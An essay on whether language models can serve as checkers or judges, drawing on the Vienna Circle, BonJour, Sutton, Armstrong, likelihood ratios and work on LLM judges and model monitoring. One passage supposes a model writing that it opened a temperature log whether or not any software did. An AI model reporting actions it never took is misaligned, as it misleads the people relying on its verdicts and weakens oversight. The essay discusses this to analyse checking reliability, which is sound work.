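# Can a system that has only words check anything? Contact with reality and the use of language models as checkers

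## The words-only argument and its terms

A language model is a computer system that predicts text. People use language models to write and, increasingly, to check whether a student's answer is right, a news story is accurate, or another AI system has made a mistake. A common objection, the words-only argument, is that no language model can check anything, because checking requires comparing a claim with the world and a model has only words. The argument matters to anyone who must decide whether to accept a model's verdict in place of a person's.

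### How a language model works and what a checker does

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until it assigns high probabilities to the tokens (words or parts of words) that actually come next. To get an answer from the finished model, software uses the model's probabilities to pick a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, borrow an example from Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). When a user asks who first walked on the Moon, the model outputs "Neil Armstrong" without looking anything up, because its training text makes that the most likely continuation.

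Most developers then train the model further on feedback. People rate its outputs, or a program tests them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Feedback from a program can test correctness. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, notes that training against a proof checker or tests of running code changes the model in response to errors measured by an independent standard, although this correction stops when training stops. A newer technique has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links it to marked gains in mathematics, coding and science.

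Producing an answer to a question is a different task from checking, which starts with an existing claim or piece of work and ends with a verdict on it. Philosophers of science draw a similar line between finding a hypothesis and testing it, and Floridi and colleagues hold that language models seem to do only the finding, unless someone adds other systems to do the testing. An AI checker is a language model asked whether something is right; research papers usually call it an "LLM judge" or a "verifier". It works the same way as a model that produces answers, but with a different prompt. Much of the suspicion of AI checkers arises because their verdicts are also strings of predicted text.

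Language models have an established use as graders. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) used a model to score documents for empirical plausibility, from 0 (the claims broke basic scientific principles) to 3 (the claims were already true). In separate runs, the model scored the same documents for expert style and internal coherence. Nearly every document scored at the top on style and coherence, so the researchers kept only the empirical score. This suggests that a model's score for whether a claim could be true can differ from its score for whether the text reads well, though it doesn't show that the empirical scores are correct.

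Fact-checkers also use models. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) cites work on checking climate claims and detecting fake news. Some researchers have models look for mistakes in manuscripts. Developers also use models to watch other models, which produce too much output for people to read in full. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) compares ways of doing this when a supervisor can verify only 10, 20 or 30% of the outputs. These include a judge that sees only text and one that also gets signals from inside the model.

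### The argument in steps

Its defenders rarely set the argument out in full. A fair reconstruction goes like this:

1. To check a claim is to compare it with the thing it is about.
2. People can do this, because they perceive things, act on them, and find out from the results when they were wrong.
3. A language model takes in text and gives out text, and has nothing else.
4. Comparing one text with another shows whether the two agree. It does not show whether either is true.
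5. So a language model's verdict on a claim is not a check of that claim.

Philosophers dispute whether anyone, human or not, can compare a sentence with the world in the way step 1 describes. Steps 2 and 3 together concern grounding, the connection through perception and action between words and the things they are about. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) says that inside the model "Paris" and "Berlin" are just two token identifiers, and that the model has no access of its own to French geography that it could use to test a sentence about it. On this view images don't help much, since a training set of pictures is only a richer kind of human-made content.

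*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a short formal proof of step 4. Engineers often call a response "grounded" when the evidence given to the model supports every claim in the response (a different sense from the one above). Let *E* be the set of claims that the evidence supports and *T* the set of true claims. If the evidence is faulty, some claim is in *E* but not in *T*, and a response consisting only of that claim is fully grounded but false.

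Step 4 is therefore right, but it applies to people as well. A bookkeeper who compares an invoice with a forged ledger also establishes only that the two agree. Step 5 doesn't account for the fact that agreement can be evidence of truth without being the same thing. Suppose a model compares the claim "the freezer stayed below minus 18 degrees last night" with the freezer's temperature log. The model is comparing text with text, but if the freezer had warmed up, a working sensor would have produced a different log and the verdict could have been different. In this report, "contact with the facts" means any such route from the facts to a verdict, whether direct or through instruments, records or other people's reports. Much of the dispute is about whether indirect contact is enough.

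### Three conclusions that people run together

Critics draw different conclusions from these steps, often within a few sentences of each other.

The most sweeping conclusion is that models can check nothing. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) comes close to this when it claims that truth and accuracy are not relevant criteria for a model's responses at all. The five steps don't support this conclusion, even if one grants every premise. Some claims are about text, such as the claim that a quotation appears in a document or that one line of a proof follows from the line before. The text these claims are about can be in the model's input, which is all that step 1 requires. How well models make such comparisons has to be measured.

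At most, the steps support a narrower conclusion, that models cannot check claims about the physical world. There is a good case for this conclusion. Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated laboratory test can produce it, with logs and standards that would expose a mistake. A model with only text can produce the same sentence because numbers like that are common in such reports, but it could not have learned from its training what is in today's sample.

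The remaining conclusion is that models do not understand what they check. This claim about minds or meanings belongs to a separate debate over whether a model's words refer to anything. It may be true without settling whether models can check things. Someone who understands what "there are six eggs in the fridge" means still cannot check it from another city. Conversely, Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, observe that a telescope does not perceive as a person does and a database does not remember as a person does, yet both do indispensable work within practices in which people control their inputs and contest their outputs. Reynolds distinguishes more exactly between showing that a system's words have content and showing that the system can detect and repair a new error.

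### Seven fault lines

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give the fullest recent statement of the case against models as judges. They divide human judgment into seven stages, pair each with what they take to be its counterpart in a language model, and call the gap between the two a "fault".

| Human stage | Counterpart in the model | Name of the fault |
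|---|---|---|
| Sensory and social information | A text prompt | Grounding |
| Making sense of the situation | Cutting the text into tokens | Parsing |
| Memory, intuition, learned concepts | Statistical similarity between words | Experience |
| Emotion, motivation, goals | Calculation through the network's layers | Motivation |
| Reasoning with causes and alternatives | Combining the text in the prompt | Causality |
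| Monitoring one's own errors and doubts | Forced confidence | Metacognitive |
| Judgment in the light of values | Predicting probable text | Value |

The words-only argument rests on the grounding fault. People begin with what they see, hear and share with others, while a model begins with symbols and has to reconstruct the rest. Newer models accept images and sound, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this access derivative because the system receives processed data and doesn't explore anything with a body. They illustrate the fault with a conversation in which one speaker says "say that again and see what happens". A person would hear the threat in the voice, but a model given the transcript may treat the remark as neutral.

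The example is weaker than it looks because the person is in the room and the model has only the transcript. A person who had only the transcript would lose the voice as well. The paper also cites evidence that models usually fall below human levels at spotting sarcasm in text, which is the fairer comparison. In a direct reply, Cabitza and Colombo find the same imbalance across all seven stages. Part of the gap comes from comparing a person who has a body, colleagues, instruments and institutions with a model that lacks the training, tools, users and organisations that surround it in practice.

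Quattrociocchi and colleagues use "Epistemia" to name the condition they fear, in which plausible language replaces evaluation and readers feel they have an answer that nobody has tested. In a popular version of the argument, Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. The doctor's explanations would sound right, but most patients would still want to leave. He then argues that a model cannot represent truth, form beliefs or check its output against the world, which combines the conclusion about understanding with the conclusion about the world.

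Part of the evidence comes from an earlier experiment on news outlets that Quattrociocchi worked on. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B) text from the homepages of 2,302 outlets and asked them to label each outlet reliable or unreliable, without examples or a definition. They compared the labels with ratings from NewsGuard, an agency whose staff assess outlets against set criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini marked a third of these unreliable. All three models wrongly flagged right-leaning outlets more often than others. In the published version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), models and non-expert people followed the same procedure, and the models used different criteria even where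 the verdicts matched.

The models' record as checkers is mixed but hardly a failure. GPT-4o mini passed about 67% of the reliable outlets and at most 15% of the unreliable ones, so it was more than four times as likely to pass a reliable outlet as an unreliable one. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and if it were 1, a pass would be no evidence of reliability. The result calls for some caution because NewsGuard's ratings are expert judgments, which may be wrong, and the models may have learned the outlets' reputations from their training text. The political skew is also roughly what one would expect if a checker relied on vocabulary.

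### Harm without error

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that Epistemia persists even when a system's answers are accurate, because the harm is that people skip the work of evaluation. This may well be a serious harm, since a newsroom or hospital that stops asking for reasons loses something even while the answers are good, and it may not notice when they stop being good.

But the claim cannot show that a model is an unreliable checker. Suppose one model's verdicts are right 99% of the time and another's are right 55% of the time. Both lack the inner processes on the human side of the table, so both produce Epistemia. Knowing that a model produces Epistemia therefore doesn't help you tell which of the two you have. To conclude that a model's verdicts are bad, you also need the premise that a system without those processes errs more often, or errs where nobody is looking.

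One claim they offer for that premise is that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones, only likely from unlikely. This claim can be tested, and the results so far don't clearly support it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) examines the internal states of 16 open models and reports distinct signals for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither. It also reports that the usual methods for reading such signals are unreliable. Even when a model has such a signal, its verdicts may not follow it.

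The better argument for judging a checker's reliability by its process concerns unfamiliar cases. A good record on one set of claims supports trust in similar claims, but a checker that relies on surface patterns may fail when those patterns no longer match the facts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore want tests in which familiar correlations break, or in which the right response is to withhold judgment. Those tests would provide evidence for or against a particular checker, while the absence of human processes alone does not.

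### Shanahan's milder version

Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, starts from similar observations but reaches a less absolute conclusion. In his original article, he wrote that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Some readers took him to mean that no system built on one could have beliefs. He rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He is interested in when the word "belief" fits without caveats, and the answer depends on the system in question.

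Shanahan ranks systems by how close they come to the situation in which he thinks the word "belief" was originally used, where a person finds something out and then speaks and acts differently. The lowest is the bare model, a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Next is a simple chatbot, which behaves in some way, so it becomes natural to speak loosely of what it "thinks". But if someone asks it whether a nearby pot is full of water, it can't go and look. Systems come closer as they gain image input, then the ability to fetch web pages or run code, then a body, whether a robot's or one in a simulated world.

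Step 3 therefore describes only the bare model and the simple chatbot. Many systems now in use can take in an image, search for a document or run a program, so the step as stated is false for them, and its defenders have to claim that such access is too indirect to count. Shanahan's point is about words and doesn't establish how accurate any system is, since a robot with a camera can misjudge the pot and a chatbot without one can be right about a step in a proof.

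### The questions to settle

Anyone with a particular checking job in mind has to answer several questions, some of which depend on others. Does a check require looking directly at the thing being checked, or only some way for the facts to change the verdict? What do human checkers rely on, given that much of what they know comes from records and other people? Do a model's words refer to anything, and does checking require that they do? How much can a model learn about the physical world when its training data is mostly text?

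Once those questions are answered, the next is whether a text, a proof or a running program could settle the claim at hand, or whether only a measurement could. The remaining questions are how often the checker passes wrong answers and rejects right ones, measured against independently established answers, and whether it shares the errors of the work it checks. Whether the model can be used as the checker depends on all of these answers.

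## What a check requires

The words-only argument assumes that checking a claim means comparing it with the thing it is about. Two members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met between the world wars, disagreed about whether anyone can do that. Otto Neurath, a sociologist, thought that people only ever compare statements with other statements. Moritz Schlick, who led the group, thought that science would then be no better than storytelling. The philosopher Carl Hempel heard them debate at the Circle's meetings after he arrived in 1929, as he recalled in a paper that Cambridge University Press reissued as *Schlick and Neurath* (2012).

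### Neurath's machine and Schlick's fairy tale

Neurath argued in two essays of the early 1930s, both included in A. J. Ayer's anthology *Logical Positivism*, that people check a new statement by comparing it with the statements they already accept. It counts as correct if it fits, and if it clashes, people either reject it or, with great reluctance, change the accepted statements until it fits. His example of a statement to reject is that lions in Africa sing only in major scales.

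Observation reports, which the Circle called "protocol sentences", can be rejected like any other statement. Neurath imagines a scholar named Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand Kalon writes that he saw nothing in the room but a table, and with his right that he saw nothing but a bird. Both reports have the form of an honest observation, but at least one must be discarded. Neurath pictured the procedure as a sorting machine. Accepted laws and facts drive its gears, people throw reports into it, and a bell rings when a report contradicts what has already been accepted. Someone then has to replace the report or rebuild the machine.

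Critics take an AI checker to be something close to this machine, but Neurath was describing human science. If he was right, every laboratory normally works by comparing text with text, and the words-only argument counts no more against models than against human scientists.

Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, replied that on this view a fairy tale is as true as a chemistry textbook, provided the storyteller avoids contradictions. Objecting that the tale conflicts with everybody else's beliefs doesn't help, because the storyteller can ask them to change their beliefs instead. When statements contradict each other, you can remove the contradiction by dropping different ones, so you can't use consistency to decide which to keep.

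Schlick also explained that the view had seemed plausible because its defenders were thinking only of statements that actually occur in science, most of which come from observation. Neurath's machine sorts well as long as the statements fed into it come from people who have observed something. If they feed it a consistent novel set on a distant star, its bell won't ring, because the novel contains no contradictions.

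Schlick wanted instead a point where knowledge touches reality. He found it in "confirmations", his term for momentary judgments such as "here now blue". Suppose a theory predicts that anyone who looks through a certain telescope at a certain time will see a point of light meet the cross wires. An astronomer looks and judges whether this happens. Schlick thought such a judgment absolutely certain, but only while it lasts. Once the astronomer writes it down with a name and a date, it becomes a hypothesis that could be wrong because of a slip of the pen, a lie or a hallucination.

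That is a large concession. If only a confirmation could check a claim, nobody could check anything against written notes, including the astronomer who reads their own a minute later. I also don't see why a check would need certainty, since we use fallible instruments all the time. Schlick's reply does support the more modest claim that the statements must ultimately trace back to an observation that could have come out differently. Neurath could accept this, since predictions were central to his own account. He objected to the idea that any report is beyond correction.

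### The isolation objection

Philosophers call views like Neurath's coherence theories. Schlick's fairy tale is an early version of the isolation objection to these theories, which is that a set of beliefs could cohere perfectly and still have no connection with the world.

Laurence BonJour, who defended a coherence theory of justification in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), answered with an "observation requirement". Every claim in the system, except those we can know by reasoning alone, must in principle be open to a direct or indirect observational check. Observations enter the system as beliefs that occur to a person without inference, as when someone looks at a desk and finds themselves believing that a red book is on it. According to Hauptli's notes on BonJour's chapter about observation, the world outside the system causes such a belief, but the person's other beliefs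 about when their eyesight is reliable justify it.

BonJour also answered the charge that many incompatible systems could all be coherent. He required that someone actually hold the system and that it stay coherent over the long run as new observations arrive. A fairy tale can be coherent on the day someone writes it, but it is much harder to keep it consistent with those observations.

The weak point is in BonJour's wording. He wrote that the requirement guarantees "at least apparent input from the world". Hauptli (2013) objects in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* that apparent input isn't enough, because a system could contain the belief that some of its beliefs come from observation when none of them do. This is a practical problem for anyone using an AI checker. A model can write "I opened the temperature log and the readings are normal"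 whether or not any software opened the log. That sentence fits well with a favourable verdict, but the verdict is connected to the readings only if the log was opened.

Donald Davidson gave observation a smaller role than BonJour did. He held that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief", so a sensation can cause a belief but can't justify one. John McDowell answered in *Mind and World* (1994) that perceptual experience can be a reason, provided that it already has conceptual content, as when someone sees *that* the box is square. He thought that without rational constraint from experience, our thinking would be "frictionless spinning in a void".

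In *Reasons for Belief*, Ginsborg (2006) thinks that McDowell conflates two senses of "reason". If I believe that it has rained because the streets are wet, my reason in one sense is the fact that they are wet. In another sense it is my *belief* that they are wet, which makes my conclusion reasonable even if I am wrong about the streets. Davidson meant the second sense, and Ginsborg argues that experiences as McDowell describes them can't be reasons in that sense. Michael Ayers rejects more of Davidson's picture. He calls it a dogma of idealism that testing beliefs by confronting them with reality is absurd, and he argues that what we perceive is no more conceptual than the world is.

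I don't think a person choosing a checker has to settle this. The dispute is about what entitles someone to a belief, and for McDowell also about how a belief can be about anything. Davidson himself accepts that the world causes our sensations and that these cause beliefs. But Ginsborg's distinction is useful, because a checker can reach a reasonable verdict from a false report and still be wrong. Someone who relies on the verdict needs to know about the report as well as the reasoning.

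### Sensation without a test

A check requires more than contact with the world. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), argued in two short essays in November 2001 that most robots could not check what they knew, even with cameras and touch sensors.

A robot plans its route using a visual routine that recognises doorways. One day the routine labels something a doorway, but the robot can't get through. In the systems Sutton (2001) had in mind, nothing registers this as a mistake, so the routine will repeat it unless a person corrects it. The robot's knowledge is grounded in sensation and action, but the robot cannot test whether that knowledge is right.

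His other example is a chair. A detector that responds to the look of chairs is grounded too, but it depends on people to say which things are chairs. If the robot can also try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it has a test that isn't settled by how the object looks, and it can use the results to correct the detector. Sutton makes the same distinction when he discusses finding the lunchroom, where he separates the procedure of walking down a flight of stairs and along a corridor from the test of whether you have arrived.

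*Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) proposes a general rule called the "verification principle". An AI system can build up and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find and correct its errors, and the system can't grow beyond what they can monitor. Sutton was criticizing the large hand-built databases of the time, which contained statements such as "Birds have wings" but had no way to check whether they were true.

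A system can also verify, in Sutton's sense, at one level and not at another. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, tested each possible move by searching through the positions that could follow. But it couldn't search to the end of the game, so it scored the positions it reached with a formula people had tuned, and it never tested the formula. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, did assess and improve its own scoring.

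These examples count against the words-only argument. The robot has senses but can't check its doorways, so grounding in perception and action isn't enough for checking. It also isn't necessary for every kind of checking. Deep Blue had no senses, yet Sutton gives it as a case of successful verification, because the rules of chess fix what follows from a move and the program had those rules.

But the verification principle requires more than most checking jobs need. Sutton wanted a system that maintains its own knowledge without human help. A kitchen scale can't recalibrate itself, but it checks the weight of flour well if someone tests the scale from time to time.

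### Reliability without understanding

The scale also has no understanding of flour. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), the Australian philosopher David Armstrong based a theory of knowledge on a similar comparison, between a person who simply sees that something is so and a good thermometer. The thermometer's reading matches the temperature because laws of nature connect the two. Armstrong thought that a belief which isn't inferred from other beliefs counts as knowledge when a similar connection ties it to the fact. A chapter of the book, available online as *Non-Inferential Knowledge (2)* (2009), argues that knowledge of this kind requires such a law-like connection.

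Armstrong reached this position from a simpler idea, that you know something if the fact itself caused your belief. For example, if a hot room causes me to believe that the room is hot, then I know that it is. The web page *David M. Armstrong* (2012) quotes his discussion of this idea at length. He saw two problems with it.

One is that a fact can cause a true belief by luck. He describes a person in a state so deranged that almost any strong stimulus makes them believe they hear a certain sound. Once, the stimulus happens to be that sound. The sound causes the belief, but the person doesn't know that the sound is there, because a bright light would have produced the same belief.

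The other problem is knowledge of the future. I may be able to tell today that I will be ill tomorrow, but tomorrow's illness can't cause today's belief. Armstrong suggests that the present state of my body may cause both the belief and the illness. In such cases, the belief and the fact vary together because they share a cause.

He concluded that reliability is enough and that the causal condition is redundant. This seems to me right for choosing a checker, because the deranged hearer is in physical contact with the sound but is useless for detecting it.

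BonJour's theory requires a believer to have some grasp of why a belief fits with everything else they accept, which would exclude the thermometer. But BonJour conceded that ordinary knowledge only approximates this ideal, which people seldom if ever reach. A rule that excludes thermometers and most human knowledge is too strict for deciding which verdicts to use. Someone needs grounds for trusting the thermometer, but that can be the person who calibrated it or who has seen its record.

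### The likelihood ratio

These cases suggest that a verdict checks a claim only if the checker is more likely to accept the claim when it is true than when it is false. The fairy tale fails this condition because its author would have written it whatever the world was like. The robot's doorway label fails it in exactly the places where the robot gets stuck. The deranged hearer fails it whenever the alternative is some other strong stimulus.

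The likelihood ratio, which came up with the news outlets, measures how strong the dependence is:

likelihood ratio = P(accept | claim is true) ÷ P(accept | claim is false)

Here P means probability and the vertical bar means "given that". Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, says what to do with the number:

odds after acceptance = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds of 4 to 1 mean the claim is four times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 80%.

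In an invented example, a pharmacy has an old vaccine fridge that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. It is in range on 80 of 100 mornings. Each morning the pharmacist wants to check the claim "the fridge is in range" and can choose from three checkers.

The thermometer accepts the claim on 95% of the mornings when it is true and 5% of those when it is false. The fluent guesser has read thousands of fridge logs but has no access to this fridge. It writes convincing entries such as "4.6 °C, within range" on 90% of mornings, whatever the temperature. The weather watcher has no access to the fridge either, but it accepts the claim after cool nights and rejects it after warm ones, because the fridge has trouble staying cold on warm nights.

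| Checker | Accepts when in range (80 mornings) | Accepts when out of range (20 mornings) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | 76 | 1 | 19 | 99% |
| Fluent guesser | 72 | 18 | 1 | 80% |
| Weather watcher | 64 | 6 | 2.7 | 91% |

The odds go from 4:1 to 76:1 for the thermometer and stay the same for the guesser. The decimal point in "4.6 °C" makes the entry look like a measurement but doesn't change the odds.

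The weather watcher has no contact with the fridge's temperature but does have contact with something that affects that temperature, much as in Armstrong's example of the illness. Its acceptance is therefore evidence. But if the pharmacist already knows that the night was cool, the verdict adds nothing, because the weather watcher has no other information. The relevant ratio is the one given everything you already know. I suspect that many verdicts based on plausibility likewise help a reader who doesn't know what is normal in a field but are nearly worthless to one who does.

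The case also shows why a checker's accuracy can mislead. The weather watcher's verdict is right on 78 of the 100 mornings. A checker that accepted the claim every morning would be right on 80, and its likelihood ratio would be 1. If the fridge were in range on 99 mornings out of 100, this useless checker would score 99% and the thermometer only 95%.

The thermometer rejects the claim on 19 of the 20 mornings when the fridge is out of range and on 4 of the 80 mornings when it is in range. A rejection therefore raises the chance that the fridge is out of range from 20% to 83% (19 of 23).

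Some claims couldn't have been otherwise. "91 is a prime number" is false and always will be, so it makes little sense to ask what a checker would have done if it were true. The ratio still applies to a collection of claims. For example, we could give the checker a hundred numbers, each with the claim that it is prime, and count how often it accepts the true claims and how often it accepts the false ones.

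### How facts reach a checker through reports

Under this condition, a checker needs contact with the facts to check claims about the physical world. If nothing reaches the checker from the fridge, or from anything that affects the fridge, the checker's verdict has the same probability whether the fridge is cold or warm, so the ratio is 1 however intelligent the checker is. A language model that receives only the sentence "the fridge was in range this morning" is in this position.

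The contact can be indirect, as with the freezer log, and the likelihood ratio measures how much each extra step weakens the check. Suppose an assistant reads the thermometer and records the result in a log, but on one morning in ten, at random, writes the opposite of what the thermometer shows. When the fridge is in range, the log entry is correct 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). When it is out of range, the entry wrongly puts it in range 14% of the time. A checker in another city that reads only the log can therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 6, which is much lower than the thermometer's 19 but still enough for a check. If the assistant copies yesterday's entry instead of reading the thermometer, the ratio will depend only on how well one morning's temperature predicts the next morning's.

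The example also shows that skill in reading the log cannot raise the ratio above what the log supports. To get further, even a better checker would need another source, such as the electricity meter or a photograph of the display.

Schlick is remembered for "What I see, I see!", but he also saw most of this. We accept well-known facts of geography and history without investigating them ourselves. Schlick wrote that we do so because we know how people come to make such statements and trust that process, regardless of how many people agree. In the terms used here, a report's value as evidence depends on how the facts produced it. Ten logs copied from one thermometer provide no more evidence than one log. Two thermometers that go wrong independently would have a joint ratio of 19 × 19, or 361, when both show the fridge in range.

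He was less willing to let reports overrule his own observations. He imagined that all the books he read and all the teachers he heard agreed with one another but contradicted much of what he saw, and said he would keep his own observations and regard everyone else as dreaming. Neurath thought he might well discard one of his own reports and adopt one of Kalon's. He attributed people's attachment to their own reports to historical accident.

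I side with Neurath, at least for everyday checks. If the fridge feels cold to my hand but two tested thermometers show 12 °C, I should believe the thermometers. My own observation deserves weight because of how it came about, and so do their readings. Schlick would be right if I had no evidence that other people's reports came from observation.

Depending on reports has a drawback, which Sutton pointed out in his complaint about databases. The checker in another city can't find out that the assistant has stopped looking, so someone else has to make sure the reports are still based on observation.

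### Errors of a new kind

A critic can accept all of this and still object to a checker that understands nothing. The thermometer has a good ratio for the faults people had in mind when they tested it, but a checker that understood what vaccines are and why cold matters would also notice faults nobody had thought of. Sutton hints at something like this when he says that people are good at knowing when their own concepts "don't apply".

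The objection describes a real danger. Suppose a new fault freezes the bottom shelf of the fridge while the top shelf, where the probe sits, stays at 5 °C. On these mornings, the claim passes the thermometer check about as often as on good ones. If a quarter of the bad mornings come from the new fault, the claim now passes on about 28% of all bad mornings, up from 5%, and the check's likelihood ratio drops from 19 to about 3.5. The pharmacist could not have foreseen this from the thermometer's past record.

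It doesn't follow that understanding is what protects a human checker. A pharmacist who opens the door and sees frost on the boxes has both more understanding than the thermometer and better access to the contents. A pharmacist who sees only the top-shelf readings will miss the frozen shelf too. The thermometer is also an extreme case, since it can respond to only one quantity. According to the critic, a language model has no understanding either, but it can respond to a great many things, and whether it copes with unfamiliar errors has to be measured.

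A fair test would give human checkers and the model the same material with planted errors, some of familiar kinds and some of kinds that neither had met in this job. It is hard to be sure that anything is new to a model trained on an enormous body of text, so the testers might invent equipment or rules for the test. They would also need to include correct items that look as strange as the new errors, because otherwise a checker could score well by rejecting everything unusual. Both the people and the model should be free to answer "I can't tell", because the critic says that understanding provides, among other things, the ability to recognise when a case is beyond you.

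The testers would then calculate a likelihood ratio for each kind of error. If the model's ratio fell to around 1 on the new kinds while the people's stayed high, the critic would have good evidence against using the model wherever new kinds of error are likely. If both fell by about the same amount, the problem would be that the errors are unfamiliar, and replacing the model with a person would not fix it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' proposal to break familiar correlations would serve the same purpose if people with the same information took the test too.

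## Finding out what human checkers rely on

People do a lot of skilled checking by reading, although the words-only argument assumes that they check well because they can see and handle the things they check. A referee for a scientific journal reads the manuscript and seldom repeats the experiment. An editor who doubts the date of a treaty looks it up in a reference book, whose author probably took the date from another book.

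Checks like these catch many mistakes. The referee may notice that the percentages in a table add up to 112, or that the reported effect is too small for the instrument to detect. But if someone invented the data carefully, the manuscript may read just as it would have after a real experiment. For fraud of that kind, the referee's likelihood ratio is close to 1, and being able to see and touch things doesn't help a referee who only reads the manuscript.

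### Relying on other people's evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in a 1985 article on what he called epistemic dependence that scientists rely on one another like this even for their own results. His example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment took more work than one person could do and required more specialities than any one author had mastered, so each author had to accept much of the paper on the others' word.

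Hardwig's principle is that if you have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for a claim, you have good reasons to believe it too. This holds even if you haven't seen their evidence and might not understand it. Anyone who rejects the principle has to say either that none of the 99 authors knew what their paper reported or that only the group knew it. Hardwig also thought that deferring to an expert is sometimes more rational than working a question out for yourself.

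As with the fridge log, someone at the start of the chain of reports still has to observe something. In the physics case, some of the authors had worked with the detector.

Philosophers disagree about how much you must know about the person you rely on. In the eighteenth century, David Hume held that we may trust reports because experience has taught us that they usually agree with the facts. Thomas Reid held that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it, since a child who waited for proof would never learn anything. Tony Coady later objected to Hume that nobody has personally checked more than a small fraction of the reports they accept against the facts, and that most of the confirmations people remember were further reports. Elizabeth Fricker answered that a listener can watch the particular speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, without having to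 justify trust in testimony in general.

The dispute matters less than one might expect when choosing a checker. Reid's principle may entitle you to believe a stranger who tells you the time, but you can't learn from it how often a given referee passes bad papers. To learn that about any checker, whether a person or a model, you need evidence of the kind Hume asked for.

### Whether a model's verdict is testimony

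Someone who agrees with Reid could still extend default trust only to people. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives reasons for doing so. Its premise is that two identical texts can deserve different treatment if different processes produced them. A person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it, and other people remember who was right about what. Listeners can ask what the person meant and what else they considered. They can also ask who the original source was, which can reveal that two accusers are repeating the same third person. The person may also keep thinking about the matter and correct the statement later. According to the essay, nobody stands behind a model's text in these ways, and models answer "I don't know" much less often than people do.

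The essay makes a strong case against its target, people who publish model text as though someone had written it, but a weaker one against AI checkers. Like a model, a thermometer has no reputation to lose, yet people rely on it. Testers can establish a model's record faster than a referee's, because they can run the model on a thousand cases with known answers. Users can also ask a model follow-up questions, although its explanation is also predicted text and may not describe how it reached its verdict. The essay gives good reason not to trust a model by default, but no good reason to ignore its record.

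Whether a model differs from a well-read person also came up in an online argument about whether a model's output means anything. A critic complained that the output lacks "adhesion", or contact with the real world. The other side replied that the world does affect the output, through the texts people write and the weights that training on those texts produces. Someone who knows a subject only from reading is also connected to it indirectly, through an author's book, so if distance from the world is a problem for the model, it is a problem for the reader too. The critic did not identify a difference between the two cases, and said instead that people have to decide whether they trust what a model produces.

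The comparison works well for settled facts. Someone who has only read about Antarctica can still reject the claim that the South Pole lies at sea level, and a model trained on similar books may be able to as well. Neither can tell you how cold it is there this morning. But the person has felt cold and climbed hills, and can use that experience to understand the book. To find out how much this matters, we have to study people who lack the experience a subject is about.

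### Learning a science by talking

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, spent years among the physicists who look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that come from events such as collisions between black holes. He could not do the calculations or help build the apparatus. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) describes how such an outsider can acquire interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a group of specialists, gained by talking with them without doing their work.

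*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument from 2000 that shows what this fluency can do. Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, whose detectors have arms four kilometres long, maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise far enough and that the longer arms would provide the rest of the improvement needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need to get enough light, and it had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could bring in noise the prototype had never shown, though he regarded such noise as a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental obstacle. Collins had found a gap in an expert's reasoning without any hands-on work on a detector, but he had taken the main lines of his case from a dissatisfied LIGO scientist.

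Collins and Evans claim that peer review would be impossible if reviewers lacked interactional expertise. They also propose the "strong interactional hypothesis" that a person with enough exposure to specialists' talk could in principle pass as a specialist in any test that uses only language. They call this a bold conjecture and accept that it may be wrong.

They test it with the imitation game, a forerunner of the Turing test. A judge questions a real member of a group and someone pretending to be one, then tries to tell them apart. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that in an early version, judges couldn't distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision by talking to them about colour. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) describes another version, in which a specialist wrote seven questions about gravitational waves, and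 Collins and a physicist both answered them. Of the nine other researchers who read the answers, seven couldn't say who was the physicist and two chose Collins.

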